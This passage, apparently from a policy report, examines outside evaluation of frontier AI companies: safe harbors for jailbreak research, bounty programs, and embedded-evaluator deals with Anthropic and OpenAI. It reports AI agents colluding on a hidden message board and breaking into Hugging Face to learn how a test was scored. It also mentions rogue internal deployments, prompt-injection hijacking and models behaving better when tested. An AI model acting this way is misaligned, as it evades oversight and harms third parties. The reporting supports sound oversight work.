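- A researcher who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with valid credentials, and most district courts that had considered the question held that this is not circumvention.
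- A researcher who spaces out queries to avoid a rate limit is staying within the limit.
- A model processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, so the prompt does not disable or bypass a technical barrier in the sense the law requires.

The office found that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. It cited Longpre and colleagues' paper, which says that legal safe harbors do not prevent account suspensions.

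The Hacking Policy Council, which had argued for the exemption, welcomed this reading of the law, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The decision reduces one risk that Longpre and colleagues described, but the office based its view on a limited record and warned that hacking into a login system could still violate section 1201. It did not settle whether a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or for breach of contract. The decision makes the section 1201 promise less important and the technical safe harbor more important. The Librarian urged Congress to take up the wider issues.

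### Reporting flaws and protection in 2026

In 2025, Longpre and 33 others published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper about what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. As Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute summarizes it, many researchers report a flaw to nobody, or tell only one developer when it affects several. Some attacks have worked on both GPT-4 and Claude 2, so telling one developer can leave another's model exposed. The paper called for safe harbors and a shared system for passing reports to every affected company. It also urged governments, when buying software, to favor AI systems that outsiders have evaluated.

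The nearest thing to a standard legal safe harbor now comes from HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws to companies. In January, HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbor for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections, and gives them a limited exemption from its terms. The promise covers only the company's own systems.

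The exemption should remove one common reason for suspending a researcher, but the statement does not mention suspensions or offer an appeal. In its guidance, but not in the statement itself, HackerOne tells companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith and not to withdraw protection retroactively. If a company and a researcher disagree, the guidance refers them to best practices but does not name anyone who could settle the dispute.

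HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have generally kept tighter control over their research programs. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, researchers must do no more than is needed to prove a vulnerability exists, and must notify the company before telling anyone else. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

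In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public program that pays for reports of some safety flaws. It accepts, for example, attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The public program excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks, which researchers must apply to join. The exclusion of jailbreaks does not mean that OpenAI has withdrawn the protection it added in 2024, because a company may allow research that it does not pay for.

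The program also rewards people who report ways to evade account suspensions or who get a model to reveal proprietary information about its reasoning. OpenAI therefore treats an outsider's access to part of a model's inner workings as a flaw to fix.

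## How AI companies have responded to demands for deeper access

Companies have been more open with evaluators they invite than with uninvited testers. In 2021, Google was lobbying for audits that compare a system's inputs with its outputs, arguing that these worked better than access to source code. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was giving outside evaluators access close to what an employee has. Companies have been much slower to loosen control over what evaluators publish than over what they see.

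### From finished models to internal records

The outside tests of 2023 and 2024 were mostly short and mostly black-box. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview in 2024, each time with the developer's cooperation. When Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it kept the model's safety filters on and did not let them fine-tune it.

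Access had improved somewhat by late 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave some evaluators models without safety measures and let some read a model's written reasoning. It offered to pay all evaluators, though some declined, and no payment depended on the results. But the contract excerpts OpenAI released required evaluators to get written approval before publishing. One excerpt also made the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator could not freely disclose the conditions it had worked under.

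Anthropic began to let METR check its arguments as well as its models. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In a later review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake METR could not have found by querying Claude.

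METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, extended this approach to four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", but could not have made them highly robust against countermeasures. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

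The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left.

All of this was voluntary, but in the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, the kind of access Google had argued against. The EU's code of practice for such models is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to having qualified outside evaluators assess models that pose systemic risks. Exceptions include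 cases where a company searches for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. Neither the law nor the code gives an organization like METR the right to enter a company on its own initiative.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the September pledges

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), it reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

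Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue against testing only finished models. The break-in happened much earlier in development, so a test shortly before release could not have caught it. Apollo added that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

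Apollo is right about the timing. It is less certain that an embedded evaluator would have caught the problem, since OpenAI's own employees had at least as much access and did not prevent the attack. Apollo also had an interest in the answer because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. Better evidence comes from two short visits that METR describes. In March, a METR employee reported several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October, METR published similar findings about OpenAI's monitoring after an exercise with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

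In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and committed the company to stronger outside assessment. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied on September 12 by promising to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. Companies including Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is weaker than Altman's promise, because a company can work with an auditor without giving it the access an employee has.

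More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations then set out what they thought such promises should mean. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18, they asked for at least the following:

- Evaluators have full editorial control. No AI company owns them, governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings.
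- Companies bring in several organizations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. Companies can redact only through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests in intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and evaluators can count on funding even after such results.
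- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The signatories included Stephen Casper and Daniel Ho, one of Raji's co-authors. Some others worked for evaluators that stood to benefit, including METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave.

### Who gets in and what they see

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, so the project was already running when Amodei made the September pledge. METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews with employees.

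OpenAI named its evaluators on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, is using them to monitor training and find problems.
- METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
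- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

The table compares the main terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo for four months, Transluce staff for six weeks, and teams from Goodfire and METR |
| What they see | Internal tools and data with employee-like access, and interviews with staff | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring systems, depending on the task, and approved staff |
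| Who pays | METR takes no payment but accepts free use of Anthropic's models | METR and Transluce take no payment, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Who controls publication | Anthropic cannot veto conclusions but can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and some subjects need its consent or are off limits |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also had to approve each member of the team, checking for security problems and conflicts of interest. If Transluce disagrees with a decision, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

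The most disputed restriction is on contact with employees. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots".

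The rule has something in common with PwC's factory audits, in which managers helped choose the workers to interview. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also pointed out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

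The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the program and thought OpenAI had chosen its evaluators well, but he argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled the White House accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible, but did not mention Altman's September 12 promise. Mowshowitz is right on the terms that Apollo and Transluce have published, because an employee who could see only selected records and needed permission to talk to most colleagues would not have ordinary employee access. The program could still grow into what Altman described. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

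Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. The work may be useful, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit. Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work, and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

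Anthropic's pledge has limits too, because METR does not have employee-like access for all its work with the company. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, METR (2026) had ordinary access through Anthropic's interface and some extra information. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

### What evaluators can publish

METR's report of November 5, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was the first large test of the new terms. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI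 was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors move faster. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

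Because some of the evidence is redacted, readers can examine only part of the case. METR published its analysis of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. For much of the rest, readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

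In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic redact any part of their review or block it altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they probably had less confidential information to disclose. If that explains why Anthropic made no redactions, deeper access will tend to widen the gap between what evaluators know and what they can publish, even when companies give up the power to block a report.

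The public still learned something from METR's access. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but METR thought the company's models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

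OpenAI's restrictions on Apollo go beyond redaction. The company cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the project. This is a change from the 2025 contract excerpt, which made the terms themselves confidential.

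Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that the worst problems may arise before a model is released. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, so people outside management will see them, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governance.

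### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI announced it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

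Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. Either way, the dismissals matter to embedded evaluators, because interviews are less useful if employees are afraid to speak. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The AI Evaluator Forum asks in its letter for protection for evaluators, but the letter's condition on retaliation does not cover the employees who talk to them.

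### Usefulness, independence and secrecy

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access does not guarantee useful results. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability is harder to achieve than expertise. Another team cannot repeat METR's analysis of Anthropic without the redacted evidence, which it would need Anthropic's permission to see.

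METR's independence is also open to question. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, so it avoids the arrangement that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. But it depends on the companies for access. A reader commenting on the summary of its Frontier Risk Report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR acknowledged that the need for good relationships had affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

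METR's published work gives some reason for confidence. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence in February was inadequate and that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence in November, and the company kept working with METR in between. But this is a short record with one unusually willing company, and it cannot show what would happen if METR found something that threatened a major product.

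The companies' strongest argument for secrecy is that some details would help competitors or attackers. Anthropic, for example, considers information about computing power and training commercially sensitive. The concern is reasonable, because a competitor that learned exactly how Anthropic had accelerated its research could copy the method, which would also speed up the development that Amodei wanted to slow. Information shared with evaluators could also be stolen. METR uses codenames for unreleased models and restricts their outputs to the staff testing them, but in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

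The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories also accept redactions that protect commercial secrets, but they wanted to limit these to critical interests. Anthropic's agreement with METR covered any non-public information, and Anthropic decided what to remove. In an audit of how fast a company is advancing, the same document may be both evidence of danger and a commercial secret, so the company has a reason to withhold it whatever it shows.

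Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. The company declined, saying that disclosure could help other developers. On December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that this might justify not publishing the material, but said it did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy on those terms by December 11.
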